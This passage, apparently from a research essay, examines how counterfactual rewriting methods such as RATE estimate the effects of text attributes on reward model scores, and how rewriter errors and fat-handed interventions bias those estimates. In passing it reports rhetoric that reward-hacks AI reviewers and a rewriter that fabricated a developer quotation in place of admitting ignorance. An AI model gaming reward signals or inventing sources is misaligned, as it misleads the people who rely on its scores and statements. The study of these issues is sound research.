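None of the experiments includes a planted error that depends on the direction of the rewrite, although such errors bias RATE. GPT-4o corrects typos whether it is adding a vowel at the start or removing one, so the vowel test contains the kind of error that double rewriting is designed to cancel. It is also unusually easy to change whether a response starts with a vowel without changing much else, since a new first word is often enough. Making an answer more helpful may involve rewriting most of it, which gives the rewriter many more chances to treat the two arms differently.

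Checking that the rewriter's errors average to zero would not rule out bias in RATE. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows why for studies that replace human participants with language models. If the simulated answers are $\delta/2$ too high for one political group and $\delta/2$ too low for the other, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by $\delta$. A rewriter would bias RATE in the same way if its errors raised the score when it added an attribute and lowered the score by the same amount when it removed one.

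Reber and colleagues presented RATE at ICML 2025, and their code is public. No other group appears to have replicated the experiments or published a direct critique. Some independent evidence suggests that rewriting can raise scores whichever way the attribute changes. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), language models rewrote scientific papers to make stronger or weaker claims of novelty, and AI reviewers scored them. For papers that human reviewers had rated low, the average score rose from 3.00 to 4.73 with stronger claims and to 3.73 with weaker ones. The estimated effect of stronger claims is therefore 1.73 when compared with the originals, but 1.00 when compared with the weaker rewrites. Rewriting itself may account for the 0.73 difference, though the AI reviewers may also prefer papers that don't overstate their novelty.

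### A test with a planted effect

A more demanding test would use an effect of known size. Wang and colleagues have built part of such a test. They modified a reward model to add a fixed number of points to any response with a chosen attribute, and added random noise to its scores. They tried three attributes that a simple text search could detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They tested whether a language model would suggest the planted attribute as a possible bias, and found that it could even when the noise was large compared with the bonus. They did not test whether rewriting recovers the size of the bonus.

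To test that, researchers could add 0.5 points for a list and 0.3 points for opening with "Certainly!", and then estimate the effect of lists. The reward model may already reward or penalize lists, so they would score the same rewrites with and without the bonuses and subtract the second estimate from the first, which should give 0.5 if the method is correct.

The researchers would also need a rewriter with a known habit. They could get one by running a short program on each rewrite to add or delete "Certainly!" at the start. The table shows the expected results if a fifth of the originals have lists, none opens with "Certainly!", and the rewriter always adds or removes the list as instructed.

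| When the program adds "Certainly!" | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After every rewrite | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Only when the rewrite adds a list (otherwise deletes it) | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Only when the rewrite removes a list (otherwise deletes it) | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Double rewriting fully corrects for the habit that affects both directions. When the habit depends on the direction, double rewriting does worse than a single rewrite, because the single-rewrite estimator uses unaffected originals in one of its two arms. In the last row, RATE's estimate is less than half of the true effect.

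A real rewriter would also sometimes fail to add or remove the list, which would push the estimate below 0.5 even without other errors. Researchers can count these failures by searching for lists in the rewrites. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) includes a similar safeguard. In its simulations, researchers generated 25 versions of each text by adjusting a language model's internal features, and measured how strongly each version showed the intended feature. They compared only the top fifth with the bottom fifth, and dropped any source text that didn't have a version in both groups.

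The same scoring method could reveal a rewriter's own habits. With the program switched off and points given only for "Certainly!", the estimated effect of lists should be zero. If the bonus were 0.3 and the estimate came out at 0.06, the share of versions in which the rewriter left "Certainly!" would be 20 percentage points higher with lists than without. Researchers could repeat this for headings, exclamation marks or anything else a program can count, and doing so on existing RATE rewrites would take very little work.

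## Other ways to build the pair

In double rewriting, the second rewrite has to restore what the first one removed, and one response in the pair is rewritten twice and the other only once. Other designs avoid one or both of these problems but usually introduce another. Several were developed to train or explain reward models, which didn't require an unbiased estimate of an effect, so they need some adjustment to provide one.

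### Rewriting in both directions at once

Wang and colleagues define a pair by giving the rewriter the same original twice, once with an instruction to make the attribute present and once with an instruction to make it absent. The estimated effect for one response is

$$R(x, \text{Re}(y, 1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(y, 0))$$

Both versions are rewritten directly from the original, so a second pass can't cause drift, and the rewriter sees the full original each time. In one RATE example, GPT-4o reduced a list of hit songs to a single vague sentence, then had to write the helpful version from that sentence. With this method, it would write the helpful version from the list itself.

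The weakness is that the original response usually already satisfies one of the two instructions. A rewriter told to remove lists from a response that has none may return the text unchanged. The pair then consists of an original and a rewrite, as in the single-rewrite design.

Suppose an ordinary rewrite makes off-target changes worth $b$ points, and a redundant one makes changes worth a share $k$ of that. The ATU is then off by $(1-k)b$, the ATT by $-(1-k)b$, and the ATE by

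$$(1-2p)(1-k)\,b$$

where $p$ is again the share of responses with the attribute. If $k=1$, the errors cancel. If $k=0$, the bias is the same as for a single rewrite. With $b = 0.3$ and $k = 1/3$, the ATU is off by 0.2 points, so the redundant pass removes only a third of the error.

Careful instructions probably lower $k$. Wang and colleagues tell the rewriter to leave mistakes and possible improvements alone unless the task requires changing them. This should make $b$ smaller, which helps in every design, but a rewriter that follows these instructions strictly will return a list-free response unchanged. Anyone using this design should therefore report how often the redundant rewrite came back unchanged. The problem is smaller for graded attributes such as length, because a rewriter can nearly always make a text longer or shorter.

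In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues used the original response instead of the redundant rewrite. They did this even for an attribute that a third of the originals already had (telling a user who believes in a conspiracy theory that staying vigilant shows responsible skepticism). Rewriting those responses in the other direction would have removed the attribute.

### Checking that only the target differs

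Wang and colleagues also tested whether their pairs differ in anything besides the target. GPT-5 mini graded nearly 500 rewrites from each of the three rewriters from 1 to 10, where 10 means every change was necessary. Between 95% and 99% of the rewrites got a 9 or a 10. But a 9 allows minor unnecessary changes, and GPT-5 mini was one of the three rewriters.

In another check, a language model saw an original and its rewrite and guessed which attribute the rewriter had changed. A second model judged that the guess had essentially the same meaning as the true target in 93% of 255 pairs. This shows that the target was usually the most noticeable difference, but the rewriter may also have changed other things, since the guess could name an added quotation and leave out a corrected comma. Asking for the second most noticeable difference would be a harder test.

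They also compared the score differences that the three rewriters produced for the same responses, and found correlations of 0.51 to 0.53. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each difference subtracts the score of the same original, which creates a correlation by itself. If the scores of the original and the rewrites were unrelated and had equal variance, the correlation would still be 0.5. The other checks make it very unlikely that the rewrites were that bad, but the correlations alone couldn't rule it out.

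Reading the pairs reveals problems that high grades can hide. One attribute was a short quotation from a named official or organisation. To add it, the rewriter took an assistant's statement that it couldn't verify information about the game *Baldur's Gate 3* and turned it into a quotation from the game's developer, Larian Studios. The rewrite has the attribute, but the assistant no longer admits that it doesn't know.

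### Comparing a chatbot's own responses

Wang and colleagues give an alternative definition that needs no rewriter. Sample many responses to the same prompt from a chatbot, and subtract the average score of those without the attribute from the average score of those with it. Then average over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[R(x,Y)\mid W=1, x] - \mathbb{E}[R(x,Y)\mid W=0, x]\,\Big]$$

This applies the naive estimator to each prompt separately. It removes confounding from the prompts, such as lists being more common in answers to how-to questions. Confounding can remain among responses to the same prompt, since the ones with lists may also be more thorough.

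Wang and colleagues call the definition natural but don't use it, because many attributes are too rare. If 1% of a chatbot's responses have an attribute, a sample of 100 responses to a prompt will contain no example of it about 37% of the time. None of the sampled originals had triple spaces between words, so this definition could not have been used to measure their effect.

For common attributes, the definition is useful, because selecting high-scoring responses favors whatever tends to accompany a high score, whether or not it causes the score. *Alignment Tampering* trained a chatbot whose better responses tended to contain the word "AI", then used outside reward models with no bias towards the word to pick the best of several responses. The more responses they had to choose from, the more often the winner contained "AI". A perfect counterfactual pair would have shown that the word had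 no effect on those reward models' scores, so a developer relying on it would not have expected the increase.

### Adding to one response and removing from another

The designs so far start from a single response, but He et al. start from two responses to the same prompt. A behaviour passes their test if adding it to the lower-scoring response ($L$) raises the score and removing it from the higher-scoring response ($H$) lowers the score.

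With $\tau$ for the true effect and $\varepsilon$ for the rewrite error, the two changes in score are

$$\text{add: } \tau_L + \varepsilon_L \qquad\qquad \text{remove: } -\tau_H + \varepsilon_H$$

A rewriter that raises the score of everything it touches helps the behaviour pass when it is added but makes it harder to pass when it is removed. An error common to both rewrites therefore can't confirm a behaviour that has no effect. He and colleagues use only the direction of each change, but subtracting the second change from the first and halving the result would give an estimate of the average effect:

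$$\frac{\tau_L+\tau_H}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon_L-\varepsilon_H}{2}$$

The estimate is right if the two errors are equal. They may well not be, because a low-scoring response usually gives a rewriter more to fix. He and colleagues print three examples with full texts:

| Behaviour | Change when added | Change when removed | What else changed in the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the source before answering | +1.20 | −1.40 | "FM system" became "FM systems" |
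| Answers the question directly first | +2.73 | −1.31 | A muddled answer now states clearly that cattle cannot fly |
| Asks what kind of wave the user means | +2.47 | −0.31 | A stray question about waves on the moon disappeared |

In the cattle example, removing directness isolates its effect better than adding it does. After the removal, the better response still says that cattle can't fly, but says it later, and its score falls by 1.31 points. The addition gives the worse response a correct statement that it lacked, so the gain of 2.73 points probably reflects correctness as well as directness.

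Choosing the responses by score creates another problem, regression to the mean. Suppose two responses are three points apart, and one of those points comes from accidents of wording that a rewrite replaces. On average, any rewrite will then raise the lower score by half a point and reduce the higher one by half a point. Those changes would be taken as evidence that a behaviour affects the score, even if it has no effect. Making irrelevant rewrites of the same responses would show how large this problem is. He and colleagues made random edits, but used them only to compare the quality of the editing.

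Regression to the mean matters less if the rewriter leaves most of the wording alone, and He and colleagues restrict it to small edits. Before any rewriting, a language model checks whether each response shows the behaviour and quotes up to five phrases of at most five words each as evidence. They drop the behaviour unless it is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other. The rewriter receives the quoted phrases as anchors and must keep its edits close to them. It can decline if no small edit would work.

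On 50 pairs of responses, GPT-5 mini's average grade for removals was 9.32 out of 10, up from 7.97 with a plain instruction, and its average grade for additions was 9.60, up from 9.38. Removals probably gained more because the rewriter has to find the behaviour before it can delete it. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the anchors from the benefit of dropping unsuitable behaviours beforehand. Anchors also suit some attributes better than others. A rewriter can delete a quoted disclaimer, but a condescending tone may run through every sentence.

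### Edits made by a program

A rule-based program changes only what its rules specify, so it doesn't also polish the text. For ordinary chat responses, the rules in *DynaCF* remove headings, bullets and bold text, replace flattering or overconfident phrases with neutral ones, and delete repeated sentences. For code, they leave the logic alone and edit mainly the explanation around it. *DynaCF* also checks that the words in the edited version overlap with those in the original by at least 55% for chat, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics.

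These edits take little compute and are repeatable, but they mostly work in one direction. A program can delete headings far more easily than it can write good ones, so it is better suited to estimating the ATT than the ATU. It may also leave text that no writer would produce, such as "There are three reasons:" followed by fragments. The reward model may then be penalizing the fragments rather than the missing bullets. High overlap also doesn't guarantee the same meaning, since deleting the word "not" from a 100-word answer leaves 99% of its words in place.

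*DynaCF* averages the absolute score changes from the edits in order to give less weight to some training examples. If removing bold text raises half of the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, this average is 1, although the average effect is zero. Averaging the signed changes instead would estimate the average effect.

Some attributes can be edited exactly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, changed the final boxed answer in solutions to mathematics problems to see how strongly reward models respond to it. This edit leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but it can still change more than one property of the solution. If the working leads to 12 and the box now contains 15, the solution is both wrong and inconsistent, and the drop in score may reflect either.

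Yang and colleagues also added a fixed opening, "Sure, here is the response:", to 30% of the responses in a test set and reported how often reward models still ranked the better response first. If they chose the responses independently, only 42% of the pairs contained exactly one response with the opening. In the other pairs, the opening couldn't favor either response. Scoring every response with and without the opening would use all the data and measure the opening's effect in points.

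Several attributes that Wang and colleagues tested, including triple spaces and ending with "Hope this helps!", don't need a language model either, because a few lines of code could add them perfectly.

### Writing both versions from scratch

A language model can also write two new responses to the prompt, one with the attribute and one without. *Alignment Tampering* used GPT-4.1 mini to do this for the keyword "AI". *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (Butcher, 2024) built training pairs similarly, by prompting a model with and without a style instruction.

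Both responses in the pair come from the same model in a single pass, so the model's general style cancels out and there is no drift. The approach also suits attributes that shape a whole response, such as helpfulness, because the model can write a helpful answer and an unhelpful one directly from the prompt, without having to restore anything.

The drawback is that the two responses no longer share their content. If the differences in content are random, they add only noise, but they can add a lot of it. Suppose scores for new responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so estimating the mean difference with a standard error of 0.1 requires 800 pairs. If the differences between rewritten versions have a standard deviation of 0.5, 25 pairs are enough.

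More pairs don't help if the instruction changes the content systematically. A model that has to use the word "AI" in an answer about cooking must find something to say about AI. *Alignment Tampering* had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of responses that had similar content and differed mainly in the keyword. GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time, which the paper takes as evidence that it isn't biased towards the word. The result may also mean that working the word in often makes a response worse, and a reward model's scores would then include that loss of quality.

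Using new responses also changes which effect is measured. There are no original responses, so there is no ATT or ATU, and the result is the effect of the attribute in one model's own writing.

### Rewriting first and discarding afterwards

Any of these designs can include a filter for bad pairs. When He and colleagues built data for correcting reward models, they had GPT-4o insert a superficial behaviour into the response that annotators had rejected. A separate GPT-4o call then checked that the behaviour was present only in the rewrite and that the preferred response was still better. For one reward model, they started with 3,000 pairs, 500 for each of six behaviours, and kept 775 after this check and a length limit.

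A filter like this removes failed rewrites, but it also changes which responses the estimate covers. If inserting a behaviour works mainly in short, simple responses, the estimated effect applies mainly to those. The filter does not remove small unintended changes that appear in nearly every rewrite, because one strict enough to catch them would discard almost everything.

Filtering by the reward model's scores is a more serious problem because it can bias the estimated effect. Crome, a training method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), rewrites responses to be better or worse in one respect, then keeps the pairs that a baseline reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence. This makes sense for training, since the reward model gains little from pairs it already ranks correctly. But if an attribute raises half of the scores by a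 point and lowers the other half by a point, keeping only the pairs where it raises the score gives an average effect of 1 point instead of 0. A study that estimates effects should therefore filter pairs by their text alone.

### Repeating the same random choices

Two new responses differ partly because a language model picks each word at random. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) remove this source of difference in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Their method relies on a standard fact about sampling. Picking a word $v$ with probability $p(v)$ is equivalent to adding a random number $g_v$, drawn from what is called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each word's probability and taking the word with the largest total:

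$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_v \big[\log p(v \mid \text{text so far}) + g_v\big]$$

To build a pair, researchers generate a response, change the model so that it favors the attribute, and generate again with the same random numbers. If the original response already exists, they can draw random numbers that would have produced it. Suppose the change moves the probabilities of two possible words from 60% and 40% to 50% each. The choice of word then differs in 10% of cases with the same random numbers, compared with 50% with new ones.

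The two texts can still diverge. If each word in a 200-word response has a 1% chance of changing, about 87% of responses will change somewhere, and each change alters the context for everything after it. An inserted word also shifts the positions of later words, so they are chosen using random numbers meant for other positions. The method also needs the probability of every word, which companies seldom provide for their best models.

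This method also holds only the randomness in sampling fixed. If the altered model is more cheerful and wordier, the two responses will differ in both ways. Ravfogel and colleagues found that common ways of altering a model had considerable side effects of this kind.

The table compares these designs with double rewriting.

| Design | Passes per arm | What must be assumed | Attributes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
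| Double rewriting (RATE) | One in one arm, two in the other | Off-target changes are worth the same in both arms, and the second rewrite can restore the attribute | Reversible ones, such as the sentiment of a review |
| Rewriting in both directions | One in each | The rewriter changes as much when the attribute is already as requested | Graded ones, such as length, and ones that are hard to restore |
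| Adding and removing | One rewrite against one original, in each direction | Rewrite errors are equal for high- and low-scoring responses, and little of the gap between them is chance | Behaviours that a short quotation can locate |
| Edits by a program | No language model | The rules capture the attribute, and the result still reads naturally | Formatting, fixed phrases, final answers |
| Two new responses | One generation in each | Asking for the attribute doesn't change the rest of the content | Ones that shape the whole response, such as helpfulness |
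| Rewriting and filtering | As in the design it filters | The filter ignores scores, and the effect is the same in discarded pairs | Ones that a checker can recognise reliably |
| Same random choices | One generation in each | The change to the model affects only the attribute | Ones that a change to the model can isolate, in short texts |

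## Attributes that cannot be changed alone

All of these designs compare two texts that are meant to differ only in the target attribute. For some attributes no such pair exists, so even a perfect rewriter would have to change something else. This can happen because the attribute's definition requires the extra change, because the attribute is actually several attributes, because it is part of what the text claims, or because the text doesn't have it.

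### Changes that follow from the definition

A longer answer has more words, and the extra words either say something new or they don't. If an answer makes $k$ claims and spends $d$ words on each on average, its length is

$$n = k \times d$$

so making it longer means raising $k$, $d$ or both. A rewriter therefore can't make an answer longer and "change *nothing* else", which is what both Reber and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to do.

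The printed examples show lengthening both with and without new content. In one from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a sentence about the benefits of exercise grows from 10 words to 41. The longer version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions resistance training and cortisol, none of which is in the original. Yet the paper describes length bias as favoring longer responses even when the extra words add no substance. GPT-4o's two rewrites of the answer about stretching, by contrast, make the same points in about 115 words and about 55.

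The RATE difference on ArmoRM was −0.011 for the stretching answer and +0.010 for the answer about solid-state drives, where the longer version gives fuller explanations. Two answers are too few to show that ArmoRM rewards information and penalizes padding, but if it does, an average over both kinds of answer could be near zero and hide both effects.

Vagueness has the opposite problem, since a vaguer answer has to leave details out. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers vaguer by briefly covering more aspects, and then to make them specific again by going deeper into the most relevant one. The two versions therefore differ in breadth, depth and focus. In a printed example about research on clarification questions, the specific version is also ordinary prose, while the vague one is eight labelled points, from "Objective and Significance" to "Prospective Trajectories". Human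 annotators preferred the specific version, but the reward model preferred the vague one. The labels may have contributed to the reward model's preference, because the same study found that reward models favor structured responses.

### Attributes made of several others

The components of helpfulness can vary separately, at least in principle. An answer can be correct but badly organised, or detailed but off the point. The annotators of HelpSteer rated correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately from helpfulness. A rewriter told to make a response less helpful has to decide which component to damage, and GPT-4o decided differently for different responses:

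| Original response | Less helpful version | Most visible change | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold has risen for a second week | The rise "isn't impressive" | Opinion | 0.157 → 0.125 |
| British Columbia promised to stop changing its clocks but, as of 2021, still does | "The government" said it would stop but hasn't | Specifics and formality | 0.156 → 0.112 |
| "Horse racing" | A definition of horse racing | Length | 0.082 → 0.050 |
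| A summary of treatments for anxiety | "There are pills and talking." | Most of the content | 0.164 → 0.047 |

A single-rewrite estimate counts all four drops as an effect of helpfulness. RATE compares the less helpful version with GPT-4o's attempt to make it helpful again. That attempt scored even lower for every response except the gold report, so RATE counts those three as evidence that helpfulness lowers the score. The definition of horse racing may well be less helpful than the two-word answer if the user only wanted the name of a sport, but adding the same kind of detail would make many other responses more helpful. The average effect therefore depends on how often the rewriter makes each kind of change, and a different rewriter or dataset would give a different mix.

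Total cholesterol is a well-known example of the same problem in medicine. It includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* explains that two patients with the same total can face different risks, so the effect of "raising total cholesterol" is ambiguous even without confounding or random error. Similarly, perfect labels and any number of rewrites wouldn't settle what "less helpful" means.

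### Attributes carried by the content

The sentiment of a factual answer may depend on its claim as well as its tone. Changing "able" to "unable" in the answer about a criminal justice degree changes only one word but reverses the answer. The drop in the ArmoRM score may therefore be a penalty for falsehood and have little to do with sentiment.

One such response can strongly affect an average. In the ten HH-RLHF examples that Reber and colleagues print, the positive rewrite scores 0.020 points higher than the negative one on average. The degree answer accounts for just over a third of that, and without it the average is 0.014.

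Some of the other examples change only the tone. Two rewrites of a response recommending relaxation techniques call them "great" or "frustrating" to try without changing the advice, and their scores differ by 0.008. When GPT-4o reversed a claim by changing a list of "popular" vegetables to "unpopular" ones, the difference was 0.018. The pattern isn't consistent, however. Calling bouillabaisse a "disappointing" example of a seafood soup instead of a "wonderful" one lowered the score by 0.052, and a reader could take that word as a change of tone or as a withdrawn recommendation.

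Film reviews are easier because their sentiment is mostly opinion, but they contain facts that depend on the opinion, such as a rating. When GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" in one review, it kept the rating of 2. ArmoRM scored this positive version 0.078 and the version that GPT-4o made negative again 0.084. The contradiction between the praise and the rating is a more likely reason for the lower score than the positive sentiment. Raising the rating to 9 would have removed the contradiction, but it would also have changed something besides the sentiment.

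GPT-4o made that second kind of change in another review from the same dataset. The original calls a film ridiculous and criticises anyone who says the acting is great. The positive version calls the film amazing and criticises anyone who says the acting is terrible. It scored 0.016 points higher than the version that GPT-4o rewrote back to negative. A rewriter often has to choose between a text that no longer makes sense and a text with two changes, and an average over the dataset includes both kinds of text.

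Technical vocabulary can also add content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of jargon, the statement that exercise helps maintain a healthy weight is rewritten to say that it "promotes adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells. The new wording is harder to read, but it adds a mechanism that the original didn't mention.

### Texts that lack the attribute

The assistant's question about folding clothes is neutral, but the study coded it as negative, and two rewrites turned it into a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". A difference in score between this version and the positive one would mostly reflect the effect of misplaced adverbs on the reward model's score.

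Complexity can also be undefined. One HelpSteer response is just the word "Drama". GPT-4o's more complex version begins "Drama, in its myriad forms and multifaceted expressions", and its simplified version still discusses how drama explores human experience. The scores were 0.098 for the original, 0.068 for the complex version and 0.083 for the simplified one. RATE compares the two rewrites, neither of which is much like the original one-word answer.

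For such texts the perfect counterfactuals $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ don't exist, so there is no true effect for the estimate to match. The rewriter returns something anyway, and its scores enter the average. If a share $u$ of the responses lacks the attribute, the study estimates

$$(1-u)\,\bar\tau + u\,\bar o$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the average effect among the other responses and $\bar o$ is the average score difference between the odd rewrites. With $u = 0.3$, $\bar\tau = 0.5$ and $\bar o = -0.2$, the result is 0.29, which describes neither group.

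### Why a second rewrite doesn't help

Double rewriting cancels changes that are present in both rewrites. It does not cancel a feature that changes along with the attribute, because that feature disappears when the rewriter removes the attribute and returns when the rewriter restores it, so only one of the two texts has it.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 points for a positive tone, 0.5 for a useful answer and 0.2 for a tidy layout. The rewriter can only make the tone negative by making the answer useless, and it also tidies the layout in its first pass.

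| Version | Tone | Usefulness | Tidying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (positive) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rewritten once (negative) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rewritten twice (positive) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The single-rewrite difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the RATE difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but the effect of tone is only 0.1. RATE removes the effect of the tidying, as it should, but its estimate is further from 0.1 because the tidying had offset part of the change in usefulness. For the real answer about the criminal justice degree, the single-rewrite difference is 0.068 and the RATE difference is 0.070.

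In the theorem behind RATE, usefulness must be part of the target attribute $W$. It can't belong to the fixed features $Z$, because the rewriter changes it, or to the off-target features $\xi$, because the change depends on the direction of the rewrite. The theorem then still holds, but for tone and usefulness together, so RATE's 0.6 correctly estimates their combined effect, which the researcher didn't mean to study.

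The same calculation applies when a rewriter adds exclamation marks only to positive versions. A better rewriter could leave them out, but no rewriter can lengthen a text without adding words.

### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers of causation call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes more than its target, the way a thick finger can press two piano keys at once. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, define an intervention on a variable $X$ as a direct cause of "X and only X". They warn that their results about how many experiments it takes to discover a causal structure don't hold in general for fat-handed interventions.

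In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines distinguishes two forms of the problem. If the intervention also affects the outcome directly, this rules out causal inference. If it affects the outcome through some third variable, researchers can still check whether $X$ and the outcome are associated while holding that variable fixed.

In principle, rewriting studies always have the less serious form of the problem. A reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so the instruction to the rewriter can affect the score only through the text, and researchers can look for the third variable there. They still have to identify it and find pairs in which it stays the same. In the answer about the degree, no such pair exists because changing "able" to "unable" also changes the claim.

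Companion attributes that follow by definition don't fit this scheme well. Adding a sentence doesn't cause an answer to become longer in the way that smoking causes cancer, because the extra length consists of the added sentence. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain a similar relation between the levels of a mechanism without treating it as causal. The distinction between total and direct effects is also of little use here, because one can't change an answer's length while holding its words fixed. The distinction does work when adding a worked example makes an answer longer, since one could cut words elsewhere to keep the length the same.

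Psychologists face a worse form of this problem. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and "soft", and that researchers lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from them. A soft intervention shifts a variable without overriding its other causes. Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of adding $10,000 a year to people's incomes instead of setting each person's income.

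An instruction to make a response longer is also soft, because the new length depends on the old one. This is much less of a problem in a rewriting study, because both versions come from the same response and share most of the same influences. Researchers can also read the two texts and see what else changed, which a therapist can't do with a patient's beliefs. Eronen's pessimism therefore applies only partly to reward models.

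### Overlap

Holding a companion fixed only works if the attribute can still vary. Statisticians call this condition overlap. If $C$ stands for the features to be held fixed, then for every value $c$ that occurs,

$$0 < P(W = 1 \mid C = c) < 1$$

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain why text seems to break this rule. Their example is the effect of an email's politeness on how long the reply takes. The topic or the writing level may affect both, and nobody has a full list of such confounders. Adjusting for the entire text would avoid the need for a list, but the text also determines whether the email is polite. Given the text, the probability of politeness is therefore always 0 or 1, so there are no polite and rude emails with the same text to compare.

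Their solution is to adjust for less. They divide the text into a part that depends only on the attribute, a part that depends only on other properties, and a part that depends on both. They drop the part that depends only on the attribute and hold the rest fixed. If the politeness of an email lies entirely in a "please" and a "thank you", the remaining text could have come from a polite or a rude email. With $C$ for the parts they keep, $A$ for the attribute and $Y$ for the outcome, they estimate a controlled direct effect:

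$$\text{CDE} = \mathbb{E}_{C \mid A=1}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C, \text{do}(A=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C, \text{do}(A=0)]\,\big]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the attribute instead of observing it. The outer average covers texts that have the attribute, as in the ATT.

Gui and Veitch avoid marking these parts by hand by training a language model to predict two outcomes for every text, one as if it were polite and one as if it were rude. Under their assumptions, these two numbers keep the information about confounders and drop whatever only reveals the politeness. They can also test the method by checking whether the two numbers still predict politeness almost perfectly, in which case the overlap violation is real and the method fails.

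An auditor doesn't need to predict outcomes, since the reward model can score any text, but still has to decide what to hold fixed. In the answer about the degree, almost no part of the text depends on sentiment alone. Holding the claim fixed also fixes the sentiment, so overlap fails. Length is easier to change alone, because a rewriter can keep every claim and vary only the number of words.

Researchers could check whether their own rewrites changed an attribute alone by counting the pairs in which the attribute that tends to change with it stayed the same. If 60 of 200 lengthened answers make the same claims as their shorter versions, researchers can use those 60 pairs to estimate the effect of padding. If none do, they can't separate the effect of length from that of information without further assumptions about how the reward model combines the two.

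### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to narrow the attribute. Researchers can ask the rewriter to restate points the answer already makes, without new facts or examples, instead of asking for a longer answer. The study then measures the effect of redundant words, which fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' description of length bias better than their own instruction does. But researchers can learn little from the result about most differences in length between real responses, since longer answers usually contain more information. A second study could add facts while keeping the wording concise, but the two results still wouldn't add up to a single effect of length.

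Another option is to keep the companion attribute the same in both versions. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o turn vague answers into specific ones, they told it to keep roughly the same length. If it complied, length can't explain the difference in score. But a specific answer of the same length that covers fewer topics has to cover them in more depth, so holding length steady changed depth. Researchers can also select only the pairs in which the companion stayed the same after rewriting, but those pairs may be unusual. For example, factual answers whose sentiment can be reversed without affecting their truth are probably those in which sentiment matters least.

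Rewrites that realise the attribute in different ways can separate the components. Suppose that adding 60 words of repetition to an answer lowers its score by 0.1, while adding 60 words that contain three new facts raises it by 0.5. If the contributions simply add up, the 60 words cost 0.1 points and each fact earns 0.2. For sentiment, the researcher could ask for four versions of an answer, varying tone and truth separately:

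| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| False answer | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With these invented scores, tone is worth 0.1 points and truth 0.6, so a rewriter that turns a true, positive answer into a false, negative one would produce a difference of 0.7. A description of a degree can be grudging but accurate, so this design could have worked for the criminal justice answer. However, it requires twice as many texts, and someone has to identify the companion attribute beforehand, whereas rewriting was attractive partly because the analyst didn't need to list everything that might affect the score.

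Using several rewriters guards against the habits of any one of them, but not against changes that an attribute always brings with it. Wang and colleagues recognise that changing one attribute may bring correlated changes, and they use three rewriters from different companies partly for this reason. They take an effect that appears with all three as stronger evidence that the attribute itself is responsible. But one of their attributes was a short quotation from a named official, in answers about events that never happened. Any rewriter that adds such a quotation has to invent it, so agreement between rewriters can't separate the effect of quoting from the effect of making things up.

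In this case Wang and colleagues also tested the accompanying attribute by asking for invented details about the event, with or without a quotation. The reward model scored those responses higher too. They concluded that an attribute found by their search may be a special case of a more general bias. They also designed the search to avoid attributes that would require major changes to a response. This makes each attribute's effect easier to isolate, but leaves attributes such as helpfulness unmeasured.

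A researcher can also report the combined effect of all the attributes a rewrite changes, and label it as such. Guo and colleagues do this when they estimate the effect of rewriting a post to make it angrier, rather than the effect of anger itself. To study how reviews affect sales, they also propose a much cruder intervention that replaces ordinary reviews with five-star reviews, or with one- and two-star reviews, of the same type of product. This clearly changes more than sentiment. A combined estimate isn't misleading if it is labelled accurately, but it applies to one rewriter and one set of texts, and a developer can't use it to identify which component of the reward model's behaviour to correct.

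The only real remedy for texts that lack the attribute is to leave them out. Reber and colleagues do this by choosing whole datasets, although their comparison of single and double rewriting also includes sentiment in HH-RLHF, the source of the question about folding clothes. Selecting individual responses would be more precise, as long as researchers do it before seeing any scores. The estimate would then cover only the remaining responses, which in HH-RLHF would be mostly opinions and recommendations. Leaving out neutral answers matters because a chatbot in training can add cheerful phrases to them too. Measuring the step from neutral to cheerful separately would cover them.

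### Is there an effect to measure?

Some researchers would say that no remedy is needed because the original question has no answer. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in a study of heart disease. The causal inference blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* discusses a similar argument by Hernán and Taubman about obesity. They say that studies of obesity and mortality violate a condition called consistency, partly because they don't specify how people's weight would change. Consistency requires that someone at a certain weight has the same outcome they would have had if an intervention had given them that weight. This fails if different ways of reaching the same weight affect health differently.

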